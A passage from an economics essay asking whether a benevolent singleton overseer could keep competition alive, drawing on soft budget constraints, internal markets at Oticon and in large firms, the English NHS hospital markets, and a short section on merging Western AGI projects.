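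Established firms can also stop a newcomer by buying it. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma compared acquired drug projects whose buyers already sold a competing drug with those whose buyers did not. Buyers with a competing drug were less likely to continue development, especially when they faced little other competition or their own patent had many years left. This is what the replacement effect predicts, because a new drug is worth less to a firm whose existing sales it would displace. The economists estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were made to shut the project down. Such deals were unusually common just below the size at which the authorities review a merger.

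A singleton could review every such purchase, and a benevolent one would have no drug profits to protect. But officials can be attached to a programme for other reasons, such as the years they have spent on it. If a newcomer threatened a programme the singleton ran itself, no outside authority could review a decision to close the newcomer down.

### Why some shelter helps

If competition can be too strong as well as too weak, an overseer might improve on an open market by protecting some projects from competition. Alexander makes this case in *Studies On Slack* (2020), where "slack" means freedom from immediate competitive pressure. He imagines animals that could evolve an eye only in three steps. Each step makes an animal need 1% more food, and the eye is useless until all three are complete. Under perfectly intense competition, animals with the first part always die out before the second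 can appear. With no competition, a few animals might acquire eyes by chance, but eyes would never spread. The species does best with an intermediate level of competition.

Alexander finds the same pattern in industry. By his account, which he invites better-informed readers to correct, Japanese tariffs after the war gave Toyota time to develop a new way of making cars while its products were still inferior. American tariffs were low enough for Toyota to sell there once its cars had become better, which eventually forced American firms to learn from it. The protection was useful because real competition followed. He also cites Xerox, whose monopoly on photocopiers paid for a laboratory that invented much of the modern personal computer, although Xerox was not the first company to bring one to market.

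One reader objects in a comment on the essay that getting through the unprofitable middle stage is seldom the hardest part. Evolution and research can go in a vast number of directions, nearly all of them useless, and shelter alone does not help anyone find a good one. On this view, Bell and Xerox did well because they aimed their research at problems in their own businesses. Other readers think they did well because they hired talented people. The shelter also seems to have had limits. According to an account of Bell Labs quoted in the same discussion, researchers could wander for a time, but if their work did not interest the laboratory, managers would eventually ask them to return to the laboratory's interests or leave.

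The objection weakens the analogy with the eye more than it weakens the case for temporary shelter. An overseer would have to choose which projects to protect and for how long, and a bad choice would waste a lot of money.

Alexander's own solution is a second layer of competition. Tenure shelters researchers from having to publish every year, but the universities that offer it still compete with one another. If tenure produces better research, those universities should do better and others should copy them, so nobody has to know the right amount of slack in advance. He admits that politics and resistance to change often get in the way.

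A singleton has no outer layer of competition, so it would not fall behind anyone if it sheltered its researchers too much. It could recreate that layer by letting several funding bodies use different rules, as long as it actually moved money to the bodies whose research turned out better.

### Merging the companies that build AI

Some AI policy proposals raise a smaller version of this question. They would merge Western efforts into a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, concludes that it is very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad, but its best guess is that it would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

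A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, which might otherwise neglect safety to be first. Forethought thinks the gain could be modest, because teams inside the merged project might still race and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also has safety benefits, because companies examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and make safer products where customers can tell the difference.

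Merging AGI projects could speed up progress by pooling all the computing power, or slow it down through bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas. Forethought lists reduced innovation as a possible effect but does not estimate its size. It also doubts that rising costs will force a merger, because if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs.

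Forethought also considers managed competition within a single project. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. In a more restricted version, the project would do only the initial training and safety tests, and would have to share models close to its best with several private companies. This resembles the Bell settlement, except that the private companies would depend on a steady supply of new models. If the project also sold directly to the public, it would have the same reason Bell had to keep the best technology for itself and hinder its competitors.

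Separate projects have to sell good products soon or lose customers to a rival. A single project would open its models because its rules required it to, and Forethought points out that such rules would be easier to reverse than the pressure to survive. Forethought has seen no convincing plan to stop the project from ignoring the rules once it became powerful enough. The single project would still have to compete with China, while a singleton would have no such rival.

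## Can a benevolent overseer let losers fail?

Debt puts pressure on a firm only if the firm believes that nobody else will pay. The Hungarian economist János Kornai built a theory on this point in the 1970s. An organisation has a hard budget constraint if it must cover its costs from its own earnings, and a soft one if it expects someone else, usually the state, to make up the difference. Under the definition in Kornai (1986), the constraint gets softer as the firm comes to see a rescue as more likely. One bankruptcy therefore changes little if managers everywhere still expect help.

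Genuine competition requires letting losing organisations fail. A benevolent overseer may find this especially hard, because once an organisation is failing, rescuing it often does more good than closing it.

### Hungary after the 1968 reform

In 1968 Hungary stopped setting compulsory production targets for its state firms and told them to seek profit. Workers would share the profits, so everyone in a firm had a reason to raise them. The state still owned the firms and could tax or subsidise any of them, so this was a form of managed competition.

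Kornai and Matits (1984), in *Softness of the Budget Constraint*, examined how much profit mattered in practice, using the balance sheets of all Hungarian state firms from 1975 to 1980 (1,636 firms in 1980). They compared each firm's final profit with its "original" profit, meaning its profit before that year's taxes were deducted and subsidies added.

In 1980 the state took 1.28 times the firms' total original profit in taxes and paid out 1.09 times that profit in subsidies. Before this redistribution, 24% of firms (about 390) made a loss. Afterwards, 0.18% (about three) did. Redistribution also removed the most successful firms' advantage, reducing the number that earned more than 30% on their assets from 168 to 8.

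The correlation between original and final profitability was only 0.22, so original profitability accounted for about 5% of the variation in final profitability. The correlation was about zero in industry but 0.73 in state agriculture. Kornai and Matits suggest that this was because cooperatives and private plots, which cared about profit, dominated farming, and the state farms and the officials who dealt with them partly adapted to that.

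Profit had little to do with survival either. More than a fifth of the firms made an original loss year after year, yet only 6.5% closed or merged in five years, and these were mostly not the worst performers. In light industry in 1978, the firms about to disappear had an average original profitability of 21%, compared with 9% for those that survived throughout. Profitable firms also did not invest more in later years.

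These figures show that a manager had little to fear from a loss and little to gain from a profit. Good relations with the authorities mattered much more than customers' opinion of the product. The state controlled many prices, so a firm could make a loss because its price was too low. The figures therefore do not prove that the rescued firms deserved to close, and Kornai and Matits warn against treating original profit as a measure of efficiency. They had expected the reform to harden budgets at least somewhat and found no apparent sign of it, although they had no comparable statistics from before 1968.

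### Why a single funder finishes bad projects

Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in 1995 that even a competent funder that cares only about its returns can end up making rescues like these, so politics and incompetence are not the only possible causes. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) sets out a simplified version of the 1995 model.

Some projects are fast and others slow. A fast project costs 1 and returns a profit after one period. A slow project needs another 1 in a second period. Proposers know which kind they have, but the funder finds out only after spending the first unit. The funder receives all the measurable returns. The proposer gets a private benefit, such as a better reputation, if the project is completed, and is worse off than before if it is abandoned.

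Suppose a slow project returns 1.5 after the cost of supervising it.

1. Before it starts, the project is a bad idea, because it costs 2 and returns 1.5, a loss of 0.5.
2. After the first period, the funder has already spent 1 and cannot get it back. If it stops, it loses 1. If it spends another 1, it receives 1.5 and its total loss is only 0.5.
3. The funder therefore finishes the project.
4. People with slow projects foresee this. They expect to complete their projects and enjoy the private benefit, so they apply.

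Let *r* be the return on a slow project after supervision costs. Nobody should start a slow project if *r* is below 2, but a single funder will finish one that has already begun if *r* is above 1. The budget constraint is therefore soft when *r* is between 1 and 2.

The funder has a commitment problem, meaning it cannot bind itself now to do something it will later prefer not to do. Suppose it receives ten proposals, six for fast projects that earn 0.5 each and four for slow ones. If it finishes them all, it gains 3 on the fast projects and loses 2 on the slow ones, for a total of 1. If it had received only the fast proposals, it would have gained 3. But if it stops the four slow projects halfway to deter future applicants from proposing them, it loses 4 on them and its total is −1. A funder can acquire a reputation for toughness only by first accepting this loss.

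### How two funders can refuse

Dewatripont and Maskin's solution is to divide the money. Suppose Fund A and Fund B have one unit each. If Fund A starts a slow project, it cannot afford to finish the project alone, so the proposer has to ask Fund B for money. Fund B cannot observe how carefully Fund A has supervised the work.

Suppose the slow project pays 4 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Fund A can give the project a probability *p* of success by spending 8*p*²/3 on supervision. If Fund A could keep the whole return, it would choose *p* = 3/4. It would then spend 1.5 and receive 3 on average, leaving the 1.5 in the example above.

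Fund B, however, will want a payment *D* out of the 4 in return for its money. Fund A then keeps only 4 − *D* from a success, so it supervises less and chooses

p = 3(4 − D) / 16

Fund B expects to receive *pD*, which is highest when *D* is 2. But *p* is then only 3/8, so Fund B expects 0.75 in return for its 1. If it asks for less, its share is too small, and if it asks for more, Fund A neglects the project even further. Fund B will therefore refuse on any terms, and people with slow projects don't apply because they know this.

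The division works because it makes a rescue less efficient. A single owner of both funds would be tempted to merge them whenever a project ran late, and each merger would look like an improvement. In related work described by Maskin and Xu, Haizhou Huang and Chenggang Xu show that funders can also commit themselves to refusing rescues by deliberately holding different private information, so that they cannot agree on how best to rescue a project. This requires the funders to be independent of each other, so a singleton that could read both sets of accounts and order the funds to cooperate would lose the protection.

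More knowledge can make an overseer less willing to let projects fail. In a model by Antoine Faure-Grimaud, a stock market reveals early that a firm's project is likely to fail. The regulator can then step in before it does, and the manager, knowing this, has no reason to work hard. Knowledge that arrives before any money is spent has the opposite effect, because a funder that could recognise slow projects at the start would decline them. A superintelligent singleton might be good at recognising slow projects in advance when they are roads or power stations. With new inventions, it might know little at the start and a great deal later, so it could end up rescuing failing projects and weakening managers' reason to work hard.

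### What benevolence adds

The funder in the basic model cares only about money. An overseer that also cares about workers has a stronger reason to continue a project. Suppose closing a project harms its workers by an amount the overseer values at 0.4, and this harm arises only once people have taken the jobs. Stopping halfway then leaves the overseer worse off by 1.4 instead of 1, so it will finish any project that returns more than 0.6. A profit-seeking funder would abandon a project that returns 0.7, but the benevolent overseer would finish it at a loss of 1.3.

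A firm can also exploit this concern. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Ilya Segal in which a monopolist can cut its costs but may choose not to. Suppose it would earn 10 if it modernised and lose 5 if it kept producing without modernising. Its output in the second case would still be worth 40 to society after costs, so a benevolent government would pay up to 40 to keep it running. If the firm can bargain for half of that, it receives 20, covers its loss and keeps 15, which is more than it would earn by modernising.

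Competition between firms helps in this case. If enough other firms modernise to supply the market, the government does not need to subsidise one that has not, and a firm that waits for a subsidy will probably not get it. An overseer should therefore be wary of letting any one organisation become indispensable.

But this does not stop a single funder from completing half-finished projects, however many rivals they have. Maskin and Xu conclude that abolishing central planning or making state firms compete for customers "will not suffice" as long as the financial system remains centralised. They apply this to market socialism, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner's proposal to combine state ownership with markets. It applies equally to a singleton that lets its firms compete for customers but funds them all itself.

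Hungary's leaders were still planning to give firms more autonomy in the 1980s. Writing as a Politburo member, Havasi (1984) said in *Development of Economic Control* that the leadership wanted to use regulated markets and competition between economic units, and to transfer some of the state's ownership rights to councils inside the firms. In the same journal issue, Asztalos, Bokros and Surányi (1984) argued that Hungary would eventually need a decentralised system of competing banks. The Dewatripont-Maskin model, published in 1995, supports their emphasis on who controls the money.

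Later evidence suggests that ownership matters too. *Investment decisions and the soft budget constraint*, which followed a large panel of Hungarian manufacturers from 1989 to 1999, found that financial reforms hardened the budgets of private domestic firms, particularly small ones, but that the budgets of state-owned firms stayed soft. David Li offers one possible reason in a model that Maskin and Xu also review. In the model, managers of publicly owned firms help decide whether to continue a project, and they vote to continue even when the bank would rather stop.

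### Rejecting ideas early and hiding success

A funder that knows it will be unable to stop bad projects can try to screen them out before they start. Qian and Xu (1998) argue in *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* that this is why centralised economies rely heavily on committees and prior approval. Bureaucratic screening is the funder's best response, but it delays innovation and rejects some promising ideas. Qian and Xu (1992) described the two halves of the problem as "too early to know" and "too late to stop".

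Suppose a funder receives 100 new ideas, of which 10 are good. A good idea earns 14 after all costs. A bad one loses 1 if the funder stops it after a trial and 2 if the funder lets it run to completion. A committee can study all the proposals in advance at a total cost of 30, and it approves 6 good ideas and 9 bad ones.

| | Try every idea | Screen first |
|---|---|---|
| Funder that can stop bad projects | +50 | +45 |
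| Funder that cannot stop them | −40 | +36 |

The funder that can stop bad projects does best by trying everything. The funder that cannot stop them later does best by screening, so even a diligent committee that is open to new ideas will reject four of the ten good ones before anyone has tested them.

Hitch's account of the US Air Force's move from flying prototypes to choosing among drawings shows a similar preference for judging early, although he attributed the move largely to rising costs. An overseer may want newcomers to enter without its approval, but if it cannot let losers fail, it will have good reason to inspect every idea before admitting it. It would then fail two of the five tests instead of one.

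The damage should be greatest where people know least in advance. Maskin and Xu compare two Soviet industries. Screening worked relatively well in aerospace, where engineers understood the relevant physics from the outset, and badly in computers, where the science was still young when development began. Two industries are a small sample, and they differed in other ways, such as military priority. But the comparison explains how a centralised economy could be strong in one advanced technology and weak in another.

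An overseer may also be unable to promise that it will leave winners alone. Suppose a planner sets a factory a target of 100 machines a year and pays a bonus for every machine above that. The factory can make 120. If it does, the planner learns the factory's capacity and raises next year's target to 120. The factory has earned one year of bonuses and must now work at full capacity just to meet its target. A manager who foresees this will hold output down. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because targets go up after a success and do not come back down.

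The ratchet effect is another commitment problem. The planner would like to promise not to raise a factory's targets, but once it knows the factory's capacity, it prefers to raise them. The heavy taxes on Hungary's most profitable firms could discourage effort in a similar way. An overseer that rescues failures usually needs money to do it, and successful organisations are the obvious source.

### Insuring people instead of organisations

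A benevolent overseer could let an employer close and protect its workers directly, by guaranteeing them an income and paying for retraining. In the example above, insurance that removed the harm of 0.4 would remove the overseer's reason to finish the project that returns 0.7. Klaus Schmidt and Monika Schnitzer treat the privatisation of state firms as a trade-off between better incentives for managers and the social harm from bankruptcies and layoffs. Good insurance reduces that harm, so an overseer can allow more closures.

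Insurance removes the part of the problem that comes from benevolence, but it does not help with the original project, which returned 1.5. The funder had already spent money on that project and finished it to limit its own losses, and would do so even if the workers did not need their jobs.

The overseer would also have to be careful about whom it insured. People with slow projects avoid a tough funder because having a project abandoned leaves them worse off than never applying. If the overseer compensated them in full, they would have nothing to lose by trying, and the slow projects would return even though nobody financed the second period. Founders should keep enough to live on and to try again, but they must lose something, such as their own investment or their control of the project.

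### Giving the money to separate funds

Separate funds deal more directly with money already spent, as long as each has a limited budget and good alternatives. Suppose a fund has one unit left, and finishing the slow project would bring in 1.5 while a new project would bring in 1.6. The fund will choose the new project and abandon the slow one. Erik Berglöf and Gérard Roland use this reasoning to explain why soft budgets are less common in advanced market economies, where banks have plenty of good new projects to finance. A very rich singleton might have enough money for both projects, so it would have to limit its funds' budgets on purpose to make them choose.

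An overseer will find it harder to refuse to bail out the funds that finance projects. In another of Berglöf and Roland's models, banks rescue bad firms that they would not rescue with their own money, because they expect the government to cover the cost. The soft budget constraint has then moved from the firms to the banks. Similarly, an overseer that promises not to save projects but always refills the funds has changed very little.

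Market economies also have this problem, and Kornai (2014), in *The soft budget constraint*, objects to confining the idea to loss-making socialist firms. Maskin and Xu cite a study by Charles Goodhart and Dirk Schoenmaker of 104 failing banks, of which the authorities rescued 73 and closed 31. The cost of rescuing banks reached 27% of a year's national output in Mexico and 30% in Japan. Such rescues can still be justified, because one bank's collapse may cause depositors to withdraw their money from others.

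An overseer that has many funds may still let none of them fail, because they may all get into trouble together. Janet Mitchell calls this the "too many to fail" problem. When a bank closes, its information about borrowers is lost, and if many banks close at once, this loss may exceed the cost of saving them. A troubled bank can therefore keep lending to firms that cannot repay, expecting that other banks are doing the same and that the government will have to save them all. Enrico Perotti finds a similar danger among firms. If they sell on credit to customers who cannot pay, so many may become insolvent that a collective rescue is inevitable.

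A singleton would need funds that invested differently and did not depend on one another's survival, so that it could let one fail without endangering the rest. It would also have to avoid responding to several small failures by merging the survivors into a few large funds, because a policy of rescuing only the largest banks gives every bank a reason to grow.

### Binding the overseer by rules

The most direct solution is a rule against rescues. If a government could bind itself in advance not to subsidise Segal's monopolist, the monopolist would modernise and nobody would suffer the consequences of a refusal. But governments can repeal their own rules, and they may face an election before the benefits appear.

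A machine overseer might be more credible. Its designers could build it to follow the policy that works best when everyone can predict it, instead of choosing the best action each time. In the example with ten proposals, it would stop a slow project and accept a loss of 1, although finishing would reduce the loss to 0.5. If applicants could confirm this by inspecting the machine, those with slow projects would stay away, and it would seldom have to stop one. Nobody has tested this approach on an overseer of economic life, and it depends on applicants believing that the machine could not later revise its rule.

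Benevolence alone would not make an overseer let losers fail. An overseer that always did whatever would do the most good from that point on would rescue a slow project, and the better it calculated the benefits, the more reliably it would do so.

The rule is also hard to write, as the record with banks shows. Walter Bagehot's classic rule of 1873 is that central banks should lend only to banks that are sound but temporarily short of cash. Goodhart objects that in most cases nobody can tell these banks from insolvent ones. Penalties are difficult to set too. Philippe Aghion, Patrick Bolton and Steven Fries find that managers of failing banks may hide losses by extending bad loans if they expect to be fired, or exaggerate losses to get more money if they expect to keep their jobs. A singleton with good surveillance would have less trouble with concealment, but it would still have to decide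 whether a late project had failed or was just slow to succeed.

A complete ban on rescues is not always best either. In a growth model by Huang and Xu, a soft budget constraint can be preferable while an economy is mainly copying technologies that already work elsewhere, because few projects turn out badly. It becomes costly when the economy reaches the frontier and has to try things nobody has done before. Maskin and Xu think this fits the East Asian economies that grew fast while catching up and ran into trouble later, although one model and one region are not enough to establish the pattern. If the model is right, a singleton could be somewhat lenient towards projects whose methods are well understood, but it would need its strictest rules for experiments, which it is least able to judge before funding them.

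## What happens when firms and governments run markets inside themselves?

An overseer that divides its money among separate funds has set up an internal market, in which units of the same firm or government trade with each other or bid against each other. Companies and health services have run such markets for decades, so we can look at how their owners behaved when they disliked the results.

### The promise to leave units alone

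In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Williamson (1985) asked why a large firm can't do everything that a collection of small firms can do, and more. Suppose a manufacturer buys its supplier and tells the supplier's manager to carry on as before. Head office will step in only when that brings a net gain, for example when the two businesses could save money by coordinating. The combined firm should then never do worse than the separate firms, and should sometimes do better.

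Williamson used the term selective intervention for a firm's policy of leaving its units alone except when stepping in would help. *Is Selective Intervention Really "Impossible"?* (Foss, 2006) explains his argument that if this policy worked, a single firm could organise all economic activity. A singleton that promised to treat its firms this way would be making the same promise on a larger scale.

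To show why the promise fails, Williamson imagined that the supplier's former owner stays on as manager and keeps the unit's profit, so he has the same reason to work hard as before. But because he no longer owns the machines, he can raise his profit by running them too hard and putting off maintenance, leaving the next manager to deal with the damage. Head office therefore has to supervise him in ways that were unnecessary when he owned the business.

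The manager has reason to distrust head office too, because it now sets the price for what his unit sells to the rest of the firm and decides which costs to charge to the unit. Suppose the unit makes 1,000 parts at a cost of 8 each and sells them for 10, a profit of 2,000. If head office cuts the price to 9 and charges the unit 500 for shared overheads, the profit falls to 500, although the unit has performed just as well. Unlike an independent supplier, the manager can't refuse these terms and put his machines to another use. He may also have no way to check that head office is being honest, even when it is. Firms usually respond by paying such managers a salary, which removes much of the temptation on both sides but also gives the managers less reason to work hard.

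Invention suffers in a similar way. An independent supplier that finds a better process keeps the gain, and one that fails bears the loss. Inside a firm, the unit that buys the parts will ask for a fair share of a success, and the unit that makes them will ask for help after a failure. Both requests sound reasonable, and head office can grant them. Williamson also thought firms are more forgiving than markets, partly because they can find out why something went wrong. He considered this an advantage, but it means firms cannot draw on the extraordinary effort people make when no excuse will save them.

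Williamson later gave the underlying reason, in a passage quoted in *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids* (Foss, 2001). Head office can intervene for good purposes or for its own, and no court will enforce a promise to intervene only for good ones. Foss describes decision rights inside a firm as loans that top managers can call in. A singleton would have the same problem unless it could set up a court it could not overrule.

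### When reputation is enough

Klein (2010) points out in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?* that not everyone accepts Williamson's argument. Foss thinks "impossible" is too strong, because firms delegate decisions all the time. To protect its reputation, a head office may keep its promise even if no court can enforce it.

Suppose a team that trusts head office brings it one project a year. Four in five are good and earn 10, and one in five is bad and loses 5. If head office approves them all, it earns 7 a year on average. A team that expects vetoes searches half as hard and finds half as many projects. Head office then rejects the bad ones, but earns only 4 a year on average. Vetoing a bad project today saves 5 once but costs 3 in every later year.

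If δ is the value today of receiving 1 next year, head office should keep its promise when

loss avoided by a veto ≤ 3δ / (1 − δ)

With δ at 0.9, the right-hand side is 27, so head office will tolerate the loss of 5 but will break its promise in order to stop a project that would lose 50. For a more patient overseer, with δ at 0.99, the limit rises to 297. A singleton that expected to last very long might therefore be better at leaving people alone than a chief executive who expects to leave in five years.

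This depends on how people respond to a broken promise. If the team forgives head office after one year, head office loses only 2.7 from a veto and will stop every bad project it notices. The people under a singleton might have to forgive it quickly because they could not work for anyone else.

Knowing more can make it harder to keep a promise not to intervene, just as it does a promise not to rescue. In a later essay, *More on Selective Intervention*, Foss suggests that steep hierarchies may reduce the problem by keeping top managers further from the information they would need to intervene. He also says that a head office usually has to give up some opportunities to create value if it is to behave well.

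### Oticon's market for projects

Foss's main evidence comes from Oticon, a Danish maker of hearing aids. Its share of the world market fell from 15% in 1979 to 7% in 1987, as customers moved from devices worn behind the ear to ones worn inside it. Lars Kolind became chief executive in 1988, cut costs, and in August 1991 replaced the departments at headquarters with what he called the "spaghetti organization".

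Any employee could propose a project. Project leaders advertised for staff on an electronic noticeboard, competed with one another to attract them and negotiated their pay. Employees could join as many projects as they liked. A committee of Kolind and three other managers had to approve each project, but formally a project only had to fit Oticon's business and show a positive return over three years at a discount rate of 30%. The committee then reviewed each project every three months.

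Oticon's early results were impressive. Staff revived work on in-the-ear devices that the old organisation had shelved, some of it begun in 1979. The company halved its development time and introduced 15 new products by 1993, after introducing none in the last years of the old system. Revenue grew from 477 million Danish kroner in 1991 to 1,087 million in 1996, and the profit margin rose from 1.8% to 12.8%.

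But the committee frequently stopped approved projects or moved their staff, because technology had changed, a project had taken an unexpected direction or the original idea now looked poor. It avoided publishing general plans on the grounds that they would soon be out of date. Kolind seems to have believed that he and the committee often knew more about a project's prospects than the team did. In 1995, at a large meeting announced as "Take shots at top management!", employees complained that managers interrupted projects in seemingly arbitrary ways.

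From 1996 Oticon gradually returned to a more conventional structure. Senior managers started most projects and appointed the project leaders, and the noticeboard disappeared. In return, management adopted an explicit policy of sticking to projects it had approved, which gave employees more confidence that they could finish them.

Foss believes the interventions were the main reason for the retreat, but he also considers other causes. About 70 projects ran at a time, and nobody kept track of how many hours each employee had committed to each one. A project leader could lose key staff to another project at any moment. Some teams withheld knowledge from one another because they were competing for resources, and others lobbied the committee. Foss thinks better project management could have solved the scheduling problem without a reorganisation, and that the remaining problems were fairly small,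 though together they may have done significant harm.

Foss's explanation is plausible, but the evidence cannot establish it. He relied mostly on earlier accounts and interviewed only Kolind and one personnel manager. There was also no similar firm to compare it with that kept the project market and avoided interventions. Sales growth is inconclusive too. Sales grew by about 18% a year from 1991 to 1996 and by about 20% a year from 1996 to 1999, when the market had largely gone, but the later growth may be partly due to acquisitions and to products developed under the earlier system.

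Oticon shows how repeated interventions can do damage even when each one is sensible. The committee may often have been right to stop a project, but employees who expected it to keep changing its mind had less reason to commit themselves to the next one.

### Head offices as investors

Large companies also run internal markets for capital, in which divisions compete for investment money and head office decides who gets it. Jeremy Stein made the case for them in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Scarce Resources* (1997). Head office can take money from one division and give it to another, which Stein calls "winner-picking", while a bank can only refuse to lend to a weak business.

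Suppose divisions A and B could each invest 100, but each could raise only 50 as an independent firm. A returns 1.30 for each unit invested and B returns 1.10. As separate firms, they invest 50 each and receive 120 in total. A head office that pools the money and gives it all to A receives 130.

In Stein's model, head office may rank projects best when it oversees a small number of similar ones. If it is too optimistic about a whole industry, it can still rank the projects within that industry correctly. A singleton would lose this advantage because it would have to compare everything with everything else.

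David Scharfstein and Stein were more pessimistic in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000). The manager of a weak division gives up little by neglecting the business to lobby or look for another job, so the chief executive has to offer something to keep this manager working. Since the investment budget is the shareholders' money, the chief executive may prefer to offer extra investment instead of cash. In the example, if B ends up with 60 and A with 40, the total return falls to 118, less than the two would have earned as separate firms.

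In *The Cost of Diversity* (2000), Raghuram Rajan, Henri Servaes and Luigi Zingales argued that such transfers become more likely as divisions differ more in their resources and opportunities. They tested this on diversified American firms from 1980 to 1993 and found that firms with more varied divisions tended to invest more in divisions with poor opportunities. Investors also valued these firms less. In 1995, Philip Berger and Eli Ofek had estimated that diversified firms were worth 13% to 15% less, on average, than their parts would have been separately.

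These findings depend heavily on how researchers value a division, which has no share price of its own. They usually assume that its investment opportunities match those of independent firms in the same industry. Toni Whited (2001) showed that errors in this measure could make investment look misdirected, and she found no evidence of misdirected investment after correcting for them. Companies also choose how to divide their businesses into segments in their accounts. Belén Villalonga (2004) used more consistent data on business units and found that diversified firms were worth more than comparable single-business firms.

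The evidence does not show that head offices generally waste capital. Owen Lamont (1997) avoided part of the measurement problem by studying what oil companies did after the price of oil collapsed in 1986. They also cut investment in their non-oil businesses, compared with other firms in the same industries. A division can therefore lose investment because another part of the company is doing badly, even when its own prospects have not changed. The same might happen to rivals inside a singleton.

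### The first market in the English NHS

The National Health Service (NHS) in England offers the best evidence on internal markets, because the government has introduced competition among its hospitals twice, under different rules. Taxes pay for the service, and patients receive hospital treatment free.

In 1991 the government separated the bodies that bought hospital care from the hospitals that supplied it. Local health authorities and some family doctors received budgets and negotiated with hospitals over price and quantity. Ministers promoted competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and discouraged it after that.

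Propper, Burgess and Gossage, in *Competition and quality* (2008), used these changes to estimate the effect of competition. They compared hospitals with many nearby rivals to hospitals with few, as the policy strengthened and then weakened. The 2003 version of the study based its three measures of competition on the number of hospitals within 30 minutes' drive.

They measured quality by the share of heart-attack patients who died. Mordoh (2011) explains that researchers on hospital competition often choose this measure because heart-attack deaths are fairly common and hard to hide, and because hospitals are less able to select the healthiest patients in an emergency. Some researchers also argue that this death rate reflects the whole hospital's quality.

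Hospitals with more competition had higher death rates. The gap was widest around 1995, when the government was promoting competition most strongly. Over the whole period, according to the 2003 version, the extra deaths associated with competition outnumbered the lives saved by better medical technology. But waiting times fell in the more competitive areas. The economists interpret these results to mean that hospitals competed on price and waiting times, which buyers could easily see, and neglected aspects of care that buyers could not see.

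The study does not prove that care became worse overall. Heart-attack patients seldom choose their hospital, so a hospital might have moved money from emergency care to planned operations, where better care would win it more business. The 2003 version acknowledges that overall quality could have risen. Even so, an overseer that pays for what it can measure may get more of that and less of everything else.

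### Fixing the price

The government tried again in the 2000s. It aimed for "fixed-price, quality-driven competition" involving both NHS and independent hospitals, according to The King's Fund's *Understanding New Labour's market reforms* (2011). From 2006 doctors had to offer patients who needed planned treatment a choice of at least five hospitals. Payment depended on the patient's diagnosis, so hospitals could no longer win business by charging less. They could keep any surplus.

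A simple example shows why this might change the result. Suppose basic treatment costs a hospital 900 per patient, and better care costs another 100. If buyers notice only the price, a hospital that drops the better care can charge less and take its rivals' contracts. If the price is fixed, dropping it saves money but may drive patients away. Let *p* be the fixed price, *b* the cost of basic treatment and *c* the cost of better care. A hospital that cares only about its surplus will provide the better care if dropping it would lose at least this share of its patients:

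c / (p − b)

At a price of 1,100, the hospital will keep the better care only if at least half its patients would otherwise leave. At 1,500, the share is one sixth. A fixed price therefore protects quality only if patients can recognise good care and the overseer sets the price high enough.

By 2007, patients were moving towards hospitals with shorter waits, fewer infections and better survival after heart attacks, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016), which describes *Death by Market Power* (2013) by Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper. Propper was one of the economists who had studied the 1990s market.

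Gaynor and his co-authors compared hospitals with many rivals to hospitals with few, before and after the reform. Survival 30 days after a heart attack was 2.3 percentage points higher at hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least. They found a similar gap in deaths from all causes within 28 days. Hospitals in competitive areas did not spend detectably more, in total or per patient.

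According to NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes* (2011), an earlier version of the study estimated that the reform saved 3,354 years of life, worth £227 million a year, or about 0.2% of the £100 billion NHS budget. The estimate counts only the short-run fall in deaths, so the full benefit may be larger. Patients who lived near only one hospital gained little.

*Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Zack Cooper and three co-authors, 2011) similarly found that, from 2006, heart-attack death rates fell roughly 0.3 percentage points a year faster where competition was one standard deviation stronger.

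Allyson Pollock and other critics objected in *The Lancet* in 2011 that ambulances take most heart-attack patients to a nearby hospital, so letting people who need a new hip choose their hospital cannot explain heart-attack survival. Supporters answer that competition for hip patients may improve how the whole hospital works. Nicholas Bloom, Carol Propper, Stephan Seiler and John Van Reenen provided some support for this in 2015, when they estimated that one additional rival nearby improved a hospital's management score by 0.4 standard deviations and its heart-attack survival rate by 9.7%.

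To separate cause from effect, Bloom and his co-authors used the fact that governments rarely shut hospitals in areas where the next election will be close, so those areas have more hospitals than they otherwise would. The method strengthens the case that competition improves hospitals, but it works only because politicians protect some hospitals from closure.

The two NHS markets differed in more than their pricing, since patients had better information in 2006 and NHS spending had been growing quickly. The contrast is good evidence that the rules of an internal market matter, but it cannot show how much of the improvement came from fixed prices. If heart-attack deaths are a poor measure of the effects of competition, as critics argue, they cannot prove either that the first market was harmful or that the second worked.

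### A market that governments keep changing

The Health and Care Act 2022 moved the English NHS back towards planning. It gave local budgets to 42 integrated care boards, which are meant to bring hospitals and other services together, and ended the competition authority's role in reviewing mergers between NHS hospitals. New rules in 2024 let public bodies award many health contracts without inviting competing bids. Patients kept the right to choose a hospital for planned treatment.

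In March 2025 the government announced that it would abolish NHS England, the national body that runs the service, and move its work into the health department. Yet the government's ten-year plan, published that July, brought back some rivalry. It included trials in which part of a hospital's payment would depend on what patients thought of their care. From 2026, the best performers would also get more freedom. In September 2025 the government began publishing league tables of hospital trusts. High-ranking trusts would get more control over their surpluses, and low-ranking ones would get more support and supervision.

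In about 35 years, then, ministers have introduced competition between hospitals, discouraged it, brought it back, reduced it again and partly restored it. Each government may have had good reasons, but a new operating theatre or specialist team takes years to recoup its cost, and a hospital that expects the rules to change has less reason to invest in competing under the current ones. Elections cause some of this instability. A singleton might not hold elections, but it could still change its mind when it learned something new, as Oticon's committee did.

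### BP's carbon market

An internal market should be easier to run when the overseer wants one thing and can measure it. In 1998 the oil company BP set a target of cutting its greenhouse gas emissions to 10% below their 1990 level by 2010. It gave its business units emission permits and let them trade the permits with each other, first in a pilot scheme and from 2000 across the company. A unit that could cut emissions cheaply could sell permits to one that could not. BP reached the target in 2001, nine years early.

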